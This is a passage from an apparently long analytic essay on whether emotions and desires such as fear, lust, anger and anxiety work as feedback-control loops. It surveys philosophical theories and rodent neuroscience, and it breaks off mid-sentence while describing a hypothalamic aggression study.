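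Hatzimoysis (2024), in *Valent Representation*, raises the opposite worry, that states of this kind fit very simple organisms and hardly any others. Cochrane took inspiration from the philosopher Ruth Millikan's "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. Hatzimoysis gives the example of the wild lima bean. When an insect chews its leaves, the plant releases an airborne chemical that makes its leaves secrete sugar, which attracts ants that attack the insect. The chemical means both "there is a herbivore" and "start defending". A clam also burrows deeper when it detects chemicals from crabs that are feeding on other clams.

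More complex animals seem to keep a signal's information separate from its instruction. According to research that Hatzimoysis cites, prairie dogs, canyon wrens and paper wasps can check whether a signal is true, or accept its information without following its instruction. An animal might hear an alarm call, register that a predator is near, and stay where it is. It could hardly do this if the information and the instruction were a single state.

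Cochrane defends the plausibility of automatic responses in *Replies to Hatzimoysis, Hufendiek and Sievers, Majeed, Gerrans, and Whiting* (2024). His theory can also accommodate the prairie dogs, because he holds that description, evaluation and action begin as one and that later developments separate them. For example, a detector can have a threshold or trigger several responses, and one loop can inhibit another. This answers the objection fairly well if the theory concerns how minds began. It is less convincing as a defence of Cochrane's claim that a human emotion combines all three in a single basic function, since a frightened person may run, hide or telephone for help.

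### From pain to character

Cochrane builds the rest of the mind by adding layers to these loops.

| Layer | What the animal or person registers | What this triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily regulation | Heat, or a lack of food | Backing away, or feeding |
| Pain and pleasure | A harm or benefit together with the response to it | More attention |
| Emotion | A contrast with another time, another person or what might have been | Fleeing, retching and so on |
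| Bodily feeling | Whether the body's reaction can cope | Continuing or holding back |
| Social emotion | A departure from the relationship the person expects | Expressions in the face, voice and posture |
| Reasoning | Whether a reaction was accurate and what follows from it | Correcting or overruling it |
| Character | What happens to the people and causes the person loves or hates | Putting those concerns first |

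In the second layer, pleasure represents success and pain represents failure. An animal feels pleasure when it is pursuing something good and has managed to get some of it, and pain when it is trying to avoid a harm that is still present. Cochrane proposes that

intensity of pain or pleasure = response × object,

where both quantities are as the animal detects them. If either is zero, it should feel neither pain nor pleasure. This explains why yearning for something absent is not pleasant, however strong the yearning is. It also explains why a steady toothache keeps hurting, which was difficult for theories that tie feeling to the rate at which an error changes. The harm is still there and the body is still trying to get rid of it. Cochrane hopes that experiments will confirm the equation.

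Pain then draws attention to the problem, which strengthens the response. Cochrane treats this as another negative feedback loop, but the fact that pain triggers something doesn't make the feedback negative. By Cochrane's own equation, the feedback begins as positive and becomes negative only if the underlying response removes the harm or satisfies the need. Suppose the harm is 4 and the response is 3, so the pain is 12. If attention raises the response to 5, the pain rises to 20. The pain falls only when the response starts to work, say by reducing the harm to 1, which brings the pain down to 5. With pleasure, attention makes the animal pursue the good thing harder, which increases the pleasure until the animal has had enough.

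Emotions add a comparison between the present situation and another one. Fear compares it with a harm still to come, jealousy with what someone else is getting, and regret with what might have happened instead. In Cochrane's diagram of fear, a basic loop makes the animal avoid a harmful thing, and an extra detector responds when signs of that thing increase. So a faint but strengthening smell of a predator can make an animal leave before the basic loop would respond. The detector works like the term in an industrial controller that responds to how fast an error is changing. But a snarling dog standing still two meters away is also frightening, even though nothing is increasing. Cochrane can fall back on his broader claim that fear represents an upcoming harm, which an animal may remember or imagine, but then the extra detector is only one source of fear.

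Fear still fits the fifth condition, because running away makes the harm less likely. Regret fits less well, because a woman who regrets turning down a job can't change that decision. She may apply for another job, and her regret may fade if she gets one. But then her behavior regulates her present employment, while her regret is about the past decision.

The next layer uses bodily feelings to distinguish anger from sadness. Suppose someone steals a man's bicycle. He wants the bicycle, registers its loss, and begins to prepare to get it back. If he senses that his body can do this, he is angry. If he senses that it can't, he is sad, and a further response suppresses the preparation. Cochrane expects anger to turn into sadness when a person discovers that nothing can be done. He allows that someone can have an emotion without being conscious of any bodily change, but some emotions, such as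 sadness, need this extra information about the body.

Social emotions regulate relationships. Cochrane says that people who know each other expect a certain closeness and a certain amount of support from each other, and that they express emotions to restore the relationship they expect. If a wife treats her husband coldly and he looks hurt, his expression may bring her back to her usual warmth. But if she expects more distance than he does, the relationship would end up wherever their efforts balance, as the sparrows' distance from the bread did. That balance is a settling point rather than a target, so Cochrane places this regulation in the group rather than in either person.

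Character is even less like the heat loop. It consists of long-term loves and hatreds that determine which concerns come first, so a parent's concern for a child can override fear for their own safety. Character mainly gives some loops priority over others, whereas the higher loops in Powers's hierarchy set targets for lower ones. A parent's efforts to keep a child well may form a loop, but the ranking that puts the child first doesn't measure anything or return it to a set level.

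The word "control" therefore applies more loosely toward the top of the table. The heat loop meets all five conditions and fear comes close, while character seems to organize loops without being one. Cochrane calls his account of the whole architecture speculative and the order of its levels tentative. Klein adds that Cochrane defends the view that emotions are a natural kind, a category that exists in nature and not only in our language, largely by asserting that every emotion has a suitable formal object.

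### What a comparator puts out

The philosopher Joëlle Proust, in *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, thinks that feelings are a natural kind but emotions are not. She uses "feeling" broadly for subjective experiences with a distinctive bodily quality. These include fear, cold and nausea, but also the feeling of being in control of one's movements or of having a forgotten name on the tip of one's tongue.

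In her view, every feeling is the output of a comparator and shows how far some quantity that matters to the person is from its expected value. When someone can't quite remember a name, a strong feeling of knowing it indicates that the name will probably come back, so it is worth trying a little longer. A musician may feel that a passage sounds wrong before identifying the mistake. The feeling of cold works similarly, but concerns the body.

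Emotions are a more mixed group. Fear, anger and disgust include feelings that require no concepts and prompt characteristic behavior. Envy, guilt and regret depend on concepts and background beliefs, have no bodily pattern of their own and don't lead to any one kind of action. Cold and the tip-of-the-tongue feeling need not involve an emotion. So Proust would agree with Slime Mold Time Mold that cold and fear have something in common, but would call it feeling rather than emotion. She also accepts that many comparators produce no feeling, so she doesn't equate feeling with error signals in general.

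Proust gives a different account of what fear is about. Fear's formal object comes from the job of the comparator that produces it, and its particular object comes from what the person is perceiving, remembering or imagining. The feeling provides something like "too dangerous", without the concept "dog", and the walker's perception provides the dog. This division is simple, but it needs an explanation of how the feeling is joined to its particular object. That explanation has to cover why a walker who hears a car backfire while looking at a dog may become afraid of the dog instead of the noise.

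### Recognizing what the mind is doing

Jin (2026), in *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops*, places emotions one step further from the loop. On this theory, emotions are the mind's recognition of the operations it carries out as it pursues a goal. The mind pursues each goal with a loop that compares the outcome of its actions with a target. When the outcome falls short, the mind tries new actions up to a fixed number of times. If none works, it lowers the target and tries again, and after enough failures it deletes the loop.

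A runner who aims to finish a race in 40 minutes but takes 43 illustrates the scheme. Registering the shortfall is surprise, and searching for a better way to train is nervousness. Finding one that gets her to 40 is relief. If she can't, and settles for 42, changing the target is sadness. Giving up the goal altogether is grief. If instead she finishes in 38, trying to repeat the time is excitement, succeeding and adopting it as her new target is joy, and failing to repeat it is disappointment.

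Jin developed the theory from Soar, a computer model of the mind that researchers began building in the early 1980s. When Soar can't select its next action, it devotes extra memory and processing to finding one, then stores the solution as a new rule. Jin says Soar doesn't need a module that creates emotions, only one that recognizes these patterns.

This explains why one loop can be involved in many emotions, which is hard to explain if each loop produces a single error signal. But the definitions are sometimes too narrow. A child whose best friend moves away is sad at once, before she has found a lower target she can reach. The theory also says that to feel an emotion is to recognize what the mind is doing, so nervousness would be about a search for a solution. Jin could reply that nervousness is also about the loop's goal, since the search is for a way to run faster. But a nervous runner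 is usually thinking about the race, and may not notice that she is searching for anything.

### Goals that nothing represents

A loop might also have a goal without representing one. Wajnerman Paz (2018) argues for this in *Emotion Regulation and Goal-Directedness*, in response to a debate between the psychologists James Gross and Arvid Kappas about emotion regulation. Gross treats regulation as a second process that acts on an emotion, as when someone afraid of an insect decides to breathe deeply. Kappas replied that emotions regulate themselves. For example, fear of a spider makes a person run away or kill the spider, and either action ends the fear.

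Regulation needs some purpose. If a passer-by accidentally steps on the spider, the fear ends, but nobody has regulated it. Wajnerman Paz argues that this purpose doesn't have to be a represented goal. For example, leptin from fat tissue reduces eating without any part of the body representing a goal of being full. He calls behavior goal-directed if negative feedback makes it reach the same result from different starting points and despite obstacles. A marble can roll to the bottom of a bowl from many starting points, but its behavior isn't goal-directed because it has no feedback.

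Wajnerman Paz argues that emotions are goal-directed, as Gross accepts, and that negative feedback is what makes anything goal-directed, so negative feedback is part of what emotions are. The second premise depends heavily on how "goal-directed" is defined, and someone who thinks a goal can guide behavior in other ways will reject it. Wajnerman Paz also acknowledges that nostalgia may be an exception to the rule that negative emotions bring themselves to an end.

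In one kind of thermostat, a metal strip bends as the air cools and opens a valve that sends more fuel to the furnace. Wajnerman Paz sees no reason to call this representation, because the bending directly controls the valve and no separate process uses it as information. Cochrane's heat detector controls the creature's movement just as directly, but he says that it represents heat. According to Klein, Cochrane counts the detector as a representation because it can drive the response when its usual cause is absent. The metal strip can do that too, if someone cools it with an ice cube in a warm room. Wajnerman Paz and Cochrane could therefore agree completely on how the strip works and still disagree about whether anything in it is about temperature.

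### Fear of a dog known to be harmless

A walker may sincerely believe that her neighbor's old dog is harmless and still be afraid whenever it barks. Proust's explanation is that the comparator works automatically on a limited range of information, so correcting a belief doesn't immediately change its output. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. But reassurance sometimes reduces fear, as when the owner calls out that the dog only wants to play. Proust would have to say that the reassurance changes what the walker perceives or expects.

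Cochrane can explain the fear's persistence in much the same way. The detector responds to signs of danger such as the bark, while reasoning belongs to a later layer that may stop the walker from running without reducing the detector's response. On Wajnerman Paz's account, the fear should last until she gets away from the dog or gets used to it, whatever she believes. That would explain why several uneventful meetings with the dog might help her more than a good argument.

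Jin's theory has more difficulty explaining the walker's lasting fear. Fear isn't on Jin's list of emotions, and the closest entry is nervousness, the search for a new action when things are going worse than they should. If the walker knows she is safe, nothing is going worse than it should, so the search should stop. Jin does allow that a loop can become too sensitive and react to tiny deviations. But in that case the loop's faulty sensing explains why the fear lasts, and recognizing the pattern only gives it a name.

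Her fear is also mistaken, which is harder to explain than its persistence. Feedback without representation can explain why she backs away, but a process that represents nothing can't misrepresent the dog as dangerous. Cochrane's theory includes representation, but his rule for identifying what an emotion represents may give the wrong answer. The rule is that an emotion represents whatever the response can regulate. Backing away regulates her distance from the dog whether or not it bites, so her fear could represent only that a dog is nearby, in which case it would be accurate.

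Cochrane could reply that backing away helps a living thing maintain itself only when the dog would hurt it, so the object of the fear is harm. This seems the most promising answer, and it makes the condition about life help determine what the fear is about. The loop then doesn't determine this by itself, because the same detector and retreat could be about dogs in one animal and danger in another, depending on what they do for the rest of its body.

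## Is lust a need that sex corrects?

If lust is part of a regulating loop, it isn't obvious what the loop regulates. Backing away from a dog can save a walker from injury, and drinking keeps a thirsty animal alive. Sex keeps a species going, but an animal can stay healthy without it.

Lust resembles hunger in some ways. Desire often builds during abstinence, leads a person or animal to seek a partner, and falls sharply after sex. It seems to pass Slime Mold Time Mold's test for an error signal, because successful behavior drives it to zero. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists grouped sex with hunger and thirst as a drive. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge (2018) explains that they thought of a drive as an unpleasant state that goads an animal into action. Olds (1958), whose work on brain stimulation helped to undermine drive-reduction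 theory, wrote that the theory treated drive and punishment as the same thing.

The American psychologist Frank Beach objected in 1956 that sex isn't a bodily need like thirst. An animal without water dies when its blood becomes too concentrated, but abstinence isn't known to push any bodily variable out of its survivable range. Fluid building up in the male's glands, the traditional candidate, can't explain desire in females. Beach preferred the term "sexual appetite", and he thought this appetite depended mostly on experience and on whatever was arousing the animal.

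This argument counts against a loop that protects survival, but not against every loop. Mice can also survive without company, yet Liu and colleagues found good evidence of a loop that regulates it. How desire responds to sexual contact is more informative.

During mating, contact at first increases desire. A male rat mounts a female in short bouts with pauses between them. According to Beck and Bialy's *The role of sexual reward in the temporal patterning of copulatory behaviour*, each mount raises his arousal until it crosses a threshold and he ejaculates, after which it drops to zero. This is positive feedback that ends in a single event, much as contractions during labor lead to stronger contractions until the baby is born. The rise could still be one stage of a larger loop that eventually lowers desire, but then sex would have to be rewarding while the error it supposedly corrects is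 still growing.

### Rats that worked for interrupted sex

In 1951, the psychologists Sheffield, Wulff and Backer tested whether sex is rewarding when it raises the sex drive without relieving it. A university textbook chapter, *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, describes the experiment. Male rats that had never mated ran through a maze to a female in heat. They could mount her, but the experimenters removed them before they ejaculated. The males still learned to run to her. Those that mounted most vigorously learned best, and those that showed little interest learned much less.

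If reward is a fall in drive, as Yoshida and colleagues define it, this should not have happened. Suppose a male's drive is 4 when he reaches the female and 9 when the experimenters take him away. His reward is 4 − 9 = −5, so he should learn not to approach her. His arousal will fade later in his own cage, but that would at best cancel the loss.

Keramati and Gutkin's idea of an estimated reward could explain why mounting is rewarding, if the brain treats it as a sign that relief is coming. These males had never ejaculated with a female, so they couldn't have learned this link, but it could have evolved. This explanation is plausible, but it gives up much of the original theory, because mounting would then be rewarding whether or not the animal's own drive ever fell.

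Sheffield and Roby ran a parallel experiment with saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories and so does not reduce the need for food. Rats that had never tasted it still learned a response to get it. Hungry rats also kept working for it, although a taste that only signaled food should lose its appeal when no food follows.

Hull responded by revising his drive-reduction theory, proposing that reward comes from easing the sensations that accompany a drive, such as the contractions of an empty stomach. Saccharin could then be rewarding because it puts something in the stomach. Miller and Kessen's experiment, which the chapter also describes, suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Rats learned a maze fastest when they drank milk as a reward, more slowly when the experimenters pumped the milk into their stomachs, and worst when the experimenters pumped in salt water. Taste added to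 the reward, although the rats also learned from milk they couldn't taste.

*Conditioned Hypoglycemia*, a study from McMaster University, found that drinking saccharin lowers a rat's blood sugar, apparently because a sweet taste has always been followed by sugar and the body prepares for the sugar. But lower blood sugar should make a rat hungrier, if anything, so this effect doesn't support the theory that reward is a fall in hunger.

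The mating experiment is more damaging than the saccharin one. Saccharin imitates food, so its appeal could result from a false reading. But mounting is a normal part of mating, and it took the males further from the state that was supposed to satisfy them.

### Wanting what is in front of you

Berridge thinks the strongest evidence against drive theory came from 1960s experiments with electrodes in the hypothalamus. Rats worked eagerly to turn on the current. When experimenters turned it on themselves, the rats started eating, drinking or mating. Similar electrodes gave some psychiatric patients sudden sexual urges, and the patients pressed a button for more. If desire were an unpleasant drive, the current that caused it should have been a punishment.

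An electrode excites many neurons at once, so it might have produced an unpleasant drive and a separate pleasure that outweighed it. But people also seek out desire without electrodes, as when they read erotic stories with no prospect of sex. Hardly anyone tries to become thirsty when there is nothing to drink.

Incentive motivation explains this more easily. The psychologist Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that signs of a reward acquire some of the reward's own power to attract. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that this power depends on the state of the body. In its simplest form, the idea is that

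wanting = bodily state × attractiveness of the cue.

In an experiment that Berridge describes, rats learned that a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea followed whenever a lever appeared. They found the water disgusting and shrank from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again. The rats did need salt, and that need changed their behavior by making a sign of salt attractive.

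In the case of lust, the bodily state would depend partly on hormones and the time since the last mating, and a partner would provide the cue. Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025), in *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, found a place in the mouse brain where the state and the cue seem to combine. Activating certain neurons in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus made a male sing, as courting males do, even when he was alone. He tried to mount only if he was touching something, which could be a female, another male, a toy mouse or a ball. He still mounted in the dark, but not when his face was numbed.

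Salay and colleagues then recorded 2,300 neurons in nine brain regions. In one small part of the thalamus, about 40% of the neurons fired more when the stimulation and the touch came together than during either one alone. In most of these neurons, the combined response was larger than the two separate responses added together. A rule that multiplies state by cue predicts roughly this pattern. However, the finding concerns the moment when a male starts to mount, and he may have wanted to mate long before.

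Experience also changes what an animal wants. Kippin and Pfaus (2001), in *The development of olfactory conditioned ejaculatory preferences in the male rat*, report that if a neutral odor repeatedly accompanies mating, males later prefer to ejaculate with a female that carries it. *Haloperidol challenge during copulation prevents subsequent increase in male sexual motivation* (2000) starts from the finding that male rats become more motivated after they have had sex, and reports that a drug that blocks dopamine during mating prevents this increase. Correcting a simple deficit once should not make it larger in the long run. Learning that females are rewarding explains the increase better.

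The partner matters even after a male seems satisfied. *Flexibility of neural circuits regulating mating behaviors in mice and flies*, a review, notes that a male mouse is more motivated to mate again with a new female than with the previous one. If the first mating had simply corrected a shortage of sex, it shouldn't matter who the second female was. Multiplying the male's bodily state by the female's attractiveness can explain the difference. Suppose a male mates when his wanting reaches 20, and recent sex has reduced his bodily state from 10 to 2. A familiar female with an attractiveness of 5 produces a wanting of 10, but a new one with an attractiveness of 12 produces 24.

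However, the effect of a new partner doesn't make lust very different from hunger, since people who can't finish their potatoes often have room for cake. The effect isn't universal either. Scientific American's *Good Sex Is Not a Rat Race* reports an experiment by Nafissa Ismail and James Pfaus in which male rats preferred the familiar female if their earlier mating had been slow enough.

### Wanting without liking

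If lust were a need, wanting sex more should make it more satisfying, just as a drink is more rewarding to a thirstier animal. Berridge's work shows that wanting can change without pleasure changing. He originally expected dopamine to produce pleasure, and tested this by watching rats' faces, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. When his group destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped trying to eat, but their faces still showed normal enjoyment of sweetness. When stimulation released dopamine, rats ate much more, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment.

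These experiments were about food, and sex has no equally convenient facial expression to measure. The closest evidence for sex is less clear. *Role of dopamine in anticipatory and consummatory aspects of sexual behavior* found that dopamine-blocking drugs disrupted both anticipation of sex and copulation in male rats, though they disrupted anticipation more easily.

In some people, wanting separates from pleasure as a side effect of medicine. Certain drugs for Parkinson's disease act directly on dopamine receptors, and Berridge reports that 15% or more of patients who take them develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or pursue some other activity. The compulsions usually weaken when doctors reduce the dose. The patients don't seem to get more pleasure from what they pursue, so it is hard to describe a sexual compulsion as a larger deficit that sex corrects.

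A control theorist could reply that the drug produces a false error that sex can't reduce, so the patient keeps wanting sex and is never satisfied. This fits the sexual compulsion fairly well. But many patients with one compulsion develop a second or third, so the drug would have to create separate false errors for gambling, shopping and sex. A simpler explanation is that the drug strengthens a general process of wanting, which then attaches to whatever attracts the patient.

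### Panksepp's seven systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought lust was a basic emotion with its own brain system. He listed seven such systems in mammals: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC (which he also called GRIEF) and PLAY. He used capitals to distinguish the brain systems from the everyday words. He classed hunger and thirst separately, as feelings that serve the body's internal balance, so lust was closer to fear than to thirst in his scheme.

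Much of Panksepp's evidence came from stimulating areas deep in the brain. This can produce organized emotional behavior, such as attack or flight, and similar areas have similar effects in different mammals. Animals will also work to turn some kinds of stimulation on and others off, which he took as a sign that they feel something. For LUST, he relied heavily on studies of hormones and brain damage. Damage to the preoptic area can stop male rats from mating, and damage to another part of the hypothalamus can make females unreceptive. Sex hormones acting in these areas can restore mating in animals whose ovaries or testes have been removed.

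SEEKING is a more general system for pursuing rewards. Berridge quotes Panksepp's early view that dopamine causes "heightened energization of animals searching for and expecting reward". An animal looking for a mate would therefore use both SEEKING and LUST, which could help explain why one drug affects both gambling and sex. Unlike Berridge, Panksepp thought that dopamine also contributed to pleasure.

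All this is good evidence that mammals have brain machinery for sexual desire. It doesn't show whether the machinery regulates anything, because hunger and thirst have dedicated neurons too. Panksepp separates lust from hunger and thirst for what seems to be much the same reason as Beach.

### A brake that lasts for days

The best evidence for regulation is what happens in the brain after sex. Neuroscience News' *Brain Circuitry That Motivates Mating in Mice Identified* describes a study that found hypothalamic neurons controlling male mice's motivation to mate. Briefly investigating a female makes a male interested in mating for tens of minutes, but one successful mating reduces his interest for days. Interest can also persist in females, and *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* links the course of their mating to a line attractor.

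Male mice normally take about five days to recover their sex drive after ejaculating, according to Live Science's *'Sex drive switch' discovered in male mouse brain*. When a team led by Nirao Shah activated a set of preoptic neurons, the males were ready again in a second or less, and when the team silenced those neurons, the males lost all interest in mating. Drugs can also restore mating in sexually exhausted rats. *Acetylcholine nicotinic receptors play a central role* reviews experiments in which researchers injected such drugs directly into the brain's reward system. Tired muscles or empty glands therefore can't be the only causes of sexual satiety.

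Ejaculation also changes some neurons in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region that Grammer and colleagues linked to the effects of long isolation. These neurons fire more easily for days afterward, and the mice show little interest in mating during that time. Quieting the neurons makes satiated males and females mate again much sooner. Other neurons in the same region have the opposite role. *CaMKIIa+ neurons in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis* reports that silencing these other neurons made males spend less time near a receptive female and take longer to start mating, though they still preferred her to another male.

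Female mice also lose interest after their partner ejaculates. In *Post-ejaculatory inhibition of female sexual drive via heterogeneous neuronal ensembles*, Ishii and colleagues found preoptic neurons that stay active afterward. Reactivating these neurons was enough to make females approach males less. A reviewer pointed out that the researchers hadn't silenced the neurons, so the experiment couldn't show that the loss of interest depends on them.

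These findings answer part of Beach's objection. Mating changes the brain in a way that reduces further mating, and the change then wears off. This is negative feedback, even though no tissue is short of anything. The loop might regulate a brain state rather than the supply of something a tissue needs.

### Is there a target?

It is easy to invent a brain state that sex might correct. The textbook chapter describes a group of theories in which every animal has an optimal level of stimulation, and anything that moves the animal toward that level is rewarding. Sheffield's rats may have run to a female who only aroused them further because they were below their optimum. But as the chapter points out, testing this explanation requires knowing both the optimum and the animal's present level. Without those measurements, the explanation is open to the objection Byrnes made to treating sex as the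 correction of "insufficient sex".

Beck and Bialy suggest a more specific theory of their own, in which "sexual reward" builds up during a bout of mounting until it reaches an upper level, where mounting stops, then fades to a lower level, where mounting resumes. They let male rats reach a female by pressing a bar five times, and ended each visit after one bout. In some sessions, the female's vagina was surgically closed so that the male could mount but not penetrate. The number of mounts in a bout, which ranged from one to nine, did not predict how soon the rat started pressing again.

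Suppose, for illustration, that the upper level is 10, the lower level is 5, and the reward halves every 30 seconds. One male goes from 5 to 10 with five mounts worth 1 each, and another with two worth 2.5 each. Both then wait 30 seconds for the reward to fall back to 5, so the number of mounts doesn't affect the pause.

But Beck and Bialy had no separate measure of this reward. They inferred its two levels from the pauses that the levels were supposed to explain. They acknowledge that an internal clock that sets the time between bouts would account for much the same pattern. They also could not explain why rats returned to the bar sooner after bouts in which every mount involved penetration, a result that fits their theory poorly.

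The newer work on mice is better in this respect, because researchers can measure how easily a neuron fires without watching the mouse mate. They can also change the neuron's activity and see whether mating changes. So the claim that a brain state regulates mating is testable, and it has passed some good tests. But these experiments show only that mating inhibits further mating and that this inhibition slowly fades, which doesn't require a set point.

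Suppose the brake is at full strength after mating and halves each day. A familiar female interests the male once the brake has fallen to an eighth of its full strength, and a new one once it has fallen to half. He will mate every three days if he lives with the familiar female, but every day if he keeps meeting new ones. His mating rate is therefore a settling point that depends on whether the females he meets are familiar or new, though someone who saw him only with the familiar female might conclude that he had a target of one mating every three days.

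A loop with a target for sexual activity should make the male compensate for disturbances. If he mates more than usual one week, he should mate less the next, even after the brake from his last mating has worn off. If he misses several opportunities, he should try to make up for them. Researchers could test this by keeping some males away from females for two weeks and others for four. If abstinence only allows the brake to wear off, both groups should be equally eager, because recovery takes about five days. More mating after four weeks would suggest that something tracks missed matings. Equal mating would be weaker evidence against a target, because the social rebound in Liu and colleagues' isolated mice also leveled off after five days.

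The behavior of hungry mice is a small piece of evidence against treating lust as one more bodily need. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, a strong need reduces the value of meeting a different one. In the review of mating in mice and flies, male mice that had fasted spent less time mating when food was present, as the formula would predict. But when there was no food, they started mounting sooner than fed males, and more of them mated. Short-term hunger didn't make sex less attractive to them, although prolonged food restriction does reduce males' motivation to mate.

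Even if researchers found a target, lust would depend on the partner as well as on the error. Two males with the same sexual history, and so the same error, could feel very different degrees of desire if only one had a female nearby. The error would at most be the bodily state in Toates's formula.

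## Why do anger and anxiety feed themselves?

Anger and anxiety can keep growing without the sharp drop that normally ends sexual arousal, which also feeds on itself for a while. Byrnes uses this continued growth as an argument against the view that emotions are error signals. Thirsty people look for water, but angry people "seem to deliberately brainstorm additional reasons to be angry", and anxious people dwell on everything that could go wrong.

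A defender can answer that an error often grows while someone is correcting it. Someone who walks an hour to a well is thirstier on arrival than at the start. Similarly, someone who collects grievances before confronting a neighbor may be preparing a better case, and the anger may end when the neighbor apologizes. This reply doesn't work as well for a man who lies awake going over an insult from a stranger he will never meet again.

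Another possible reply is that the emotion distorts its own sensor. For Slime Mold Time Mold, fear is the amount by which perceived danger exceeds an acceptable level. If fear makes people notice more signs of danger, then perceived danger rises, and so does fear. A thermostat would have the same problem if the furnace fan blew cold air over its sensor, because the sensor would read colder the longer the furnace ran. Experiments provide some evidence for this, since anxious people pay more attention than others to threatening words, even words they aren't aware of seeing. But if fear works like this, the behavior it causes no longer drives it to zero, so fear fails the test used earlier to identify an error signal.

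Byrnes also explains anxiety more simply, as an innate reaction to expecting something bad. His example is a prisoner who knows a guard will come in the afternoon to beat him. The prisoner can do nothing about it, and each time he thinks of the guard, the reaction may start again. On this view, rumination could keep anxiety going just by triggering it repeatedly.

### Does acting on anger reduce it?

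*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants to test the common belief that anger is a pressure people can release by hitting a pillow or going for a run. It covered activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing and meditation, and activities that arouse it, such as hitting a bag, jogging and cycling.

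The calming activities reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.43 to 0.82. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the calming group would score lower than about 74% of the comparison group. According to ScienceAlert's *Venting Doesn't Reduce Anger, But Something Else Does, Says Study*, most of the arousing activities did not reduce anger, and some increased it. Jogging was the most likely to increase it. Ball games and other playful exercise seemed to lower arousal, so exertion may help if it's fun.

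These results count against the pressure theory more than against the error-signal theory. The error-signal theory wouldn't expect hitting a bag to reduce anger, because it does nothing about the offense that caused the anger, just as chewing gum does nothing about a lack of food. The success of the calming activities is harder for the theory to explain, because deep breathing does nothing about the offense either. Powers could explain it, since he thinks people feel their bodies preparing for action, and slow breathing undoes some of that preparation.

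A self-feeding loop could also explain why calming the body reduces anger. Perhaps a racing heart makes an insult seem worse, and the insult keeps the heart racing until the body is calmed. If so, arousing activities in general should make angry people angrier, but only some, such as jogging, seem to. Bodily arousal may increase anger only when people interpret it as a reaction to the insult.

### How an episode builds

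Marc Lewis, a developmental psychologist, has proposed an account of how such a loop starts, grows and settles. In his account, people's judgment of a situation causes an emotion, which in turn changes what they notice and remember, and so how they judge the situation. He therefore objects to theories in which judgment comes first and emotion is only its result. He divides an emotional episode into three phases.

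His example is road rage. A driver in the fast lane has to brake for the car in front, which triggers anger and perhaps some fear. The anger then amplifies itself. It fixes the driver's attention on the other car's red paint and expensive design, he decides that its owner is a show-off, and this makes him angrier. The episode stabilizes when his anger and his blame of the other driver sustain each other. If the other driver glances over his shoulder, the angry driver takes it as a taunt.

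In the amplifying phase, a detail as small as a raised eyebrow may turn a friendly exchange into a humiliating one. Once an interpretation has settled, it resists change, though one new fact can still overturn it. Lewis repeats another psychologist's example of a man who is furious at a painful blow from behind, but whose anger collapses when he turns around and sees that the person who hit him is in a wheelchair and couldn't help it. Lewis also thinks that each settled episode strengthens the links between its parts, so a driver who often gets angry in traffic will get angry more easily next time.

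Lewis attributes the growth of an episode to positive feedback and its stability to negative feedback. The negative feedback is easiest to see in anxiety. Anxiety makes people watchful, watchfulness helps them understand the situation, and understanding it makes them less anxious. They then watch less, become uncertain and grow anxious again. Suppose a situation would cause an anxiety of 9 in someone who wasn't watching at all, and each unit of anxiety produces enough watchfulness to remove half a unit. If a is the level of anxiety, it settles where

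a = 9 − a/2, so a = 6.

This is only a settling point, because nothing in the person has a target of 6.

Road rage doesn't seem to stabilize in this way. Blame and anger strengthen each other, which is positive feedback, so something else must stop them from growing, such as a limit on how angry a person can get. Lewis gives no equations for his theory, and it would fit almost any emotion that rises and then levels off. A more precise theory would predict how long the anger lasts.

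### Activity that keeps itself going

Neuroscientists have a simple equation for activity that outlasts its cause. Let A be the activity of a group of neurons. With no input, it leaks away at a rate proportional to its size:

dA/dt = −A/T.

T is the time constant. After T seconds, about 37% of the activity remains. Now suppose that the neurons also excite one another, so that activity A feeds back an input of wA, where w is the strength of the feedback. Then

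dA/dt = (−A + wA)/T = −(1 − w)A/T.

This is the same equation with T/(1 − w) in place of T, so feedback makes the activity last 1/(1 − w) times as long.

| Feedback w | Time constant if T is 0.1 seconds | Time constant if T is 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 0.6 | 0.25 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 0.9 | 1 second | 200 seconds |
| 0.999 | 100 seconds | 20,000 seconds |

At w = 1, the leak and the feedback cancel, and the activity stays at its current level. Above 1, the activity grows until something limits it. The same positive feedback can therefore produce persistence or growth, depending on its strength.

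This is a second way to hold a value constant, different from a thermostat's. If someone warms a room from 20 °C to 25 °C with a fan heater, a thermostat set to 20 lets it cool back to 20. Neurons with w = 1 have no preferred level. If an input raises their activity from 20 to 25, it stays at 25 until another input raises or lowers it. The feedback depends only on the neurons' own activity, so it continues whether or not the original cause is still there, and it doesn't correct anything in the world.

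A line attractor is a row of such levels in the activity of many neurons. It resembles a horizontal gutter. A marble pushed along the gutter stays where it stops, but one pushed up the side rolls back down. If w is slightly less than 1, the gutter slopes a little, and the marble slowly drifts toward the end that represents no activity.

### Aggression in mice

The neuroscientist David Anderson and his collaborators have looked for line attractors in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a part of the brain that controls fighting in mice. Stimulating certain neurons there makes males attack, and silencing them blocks aggression. But few of these neurons are active only during attacks, so Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) studied them as a group in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*. They fitted a mathematical model to recordings from six males that had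 met intruders in their cages.

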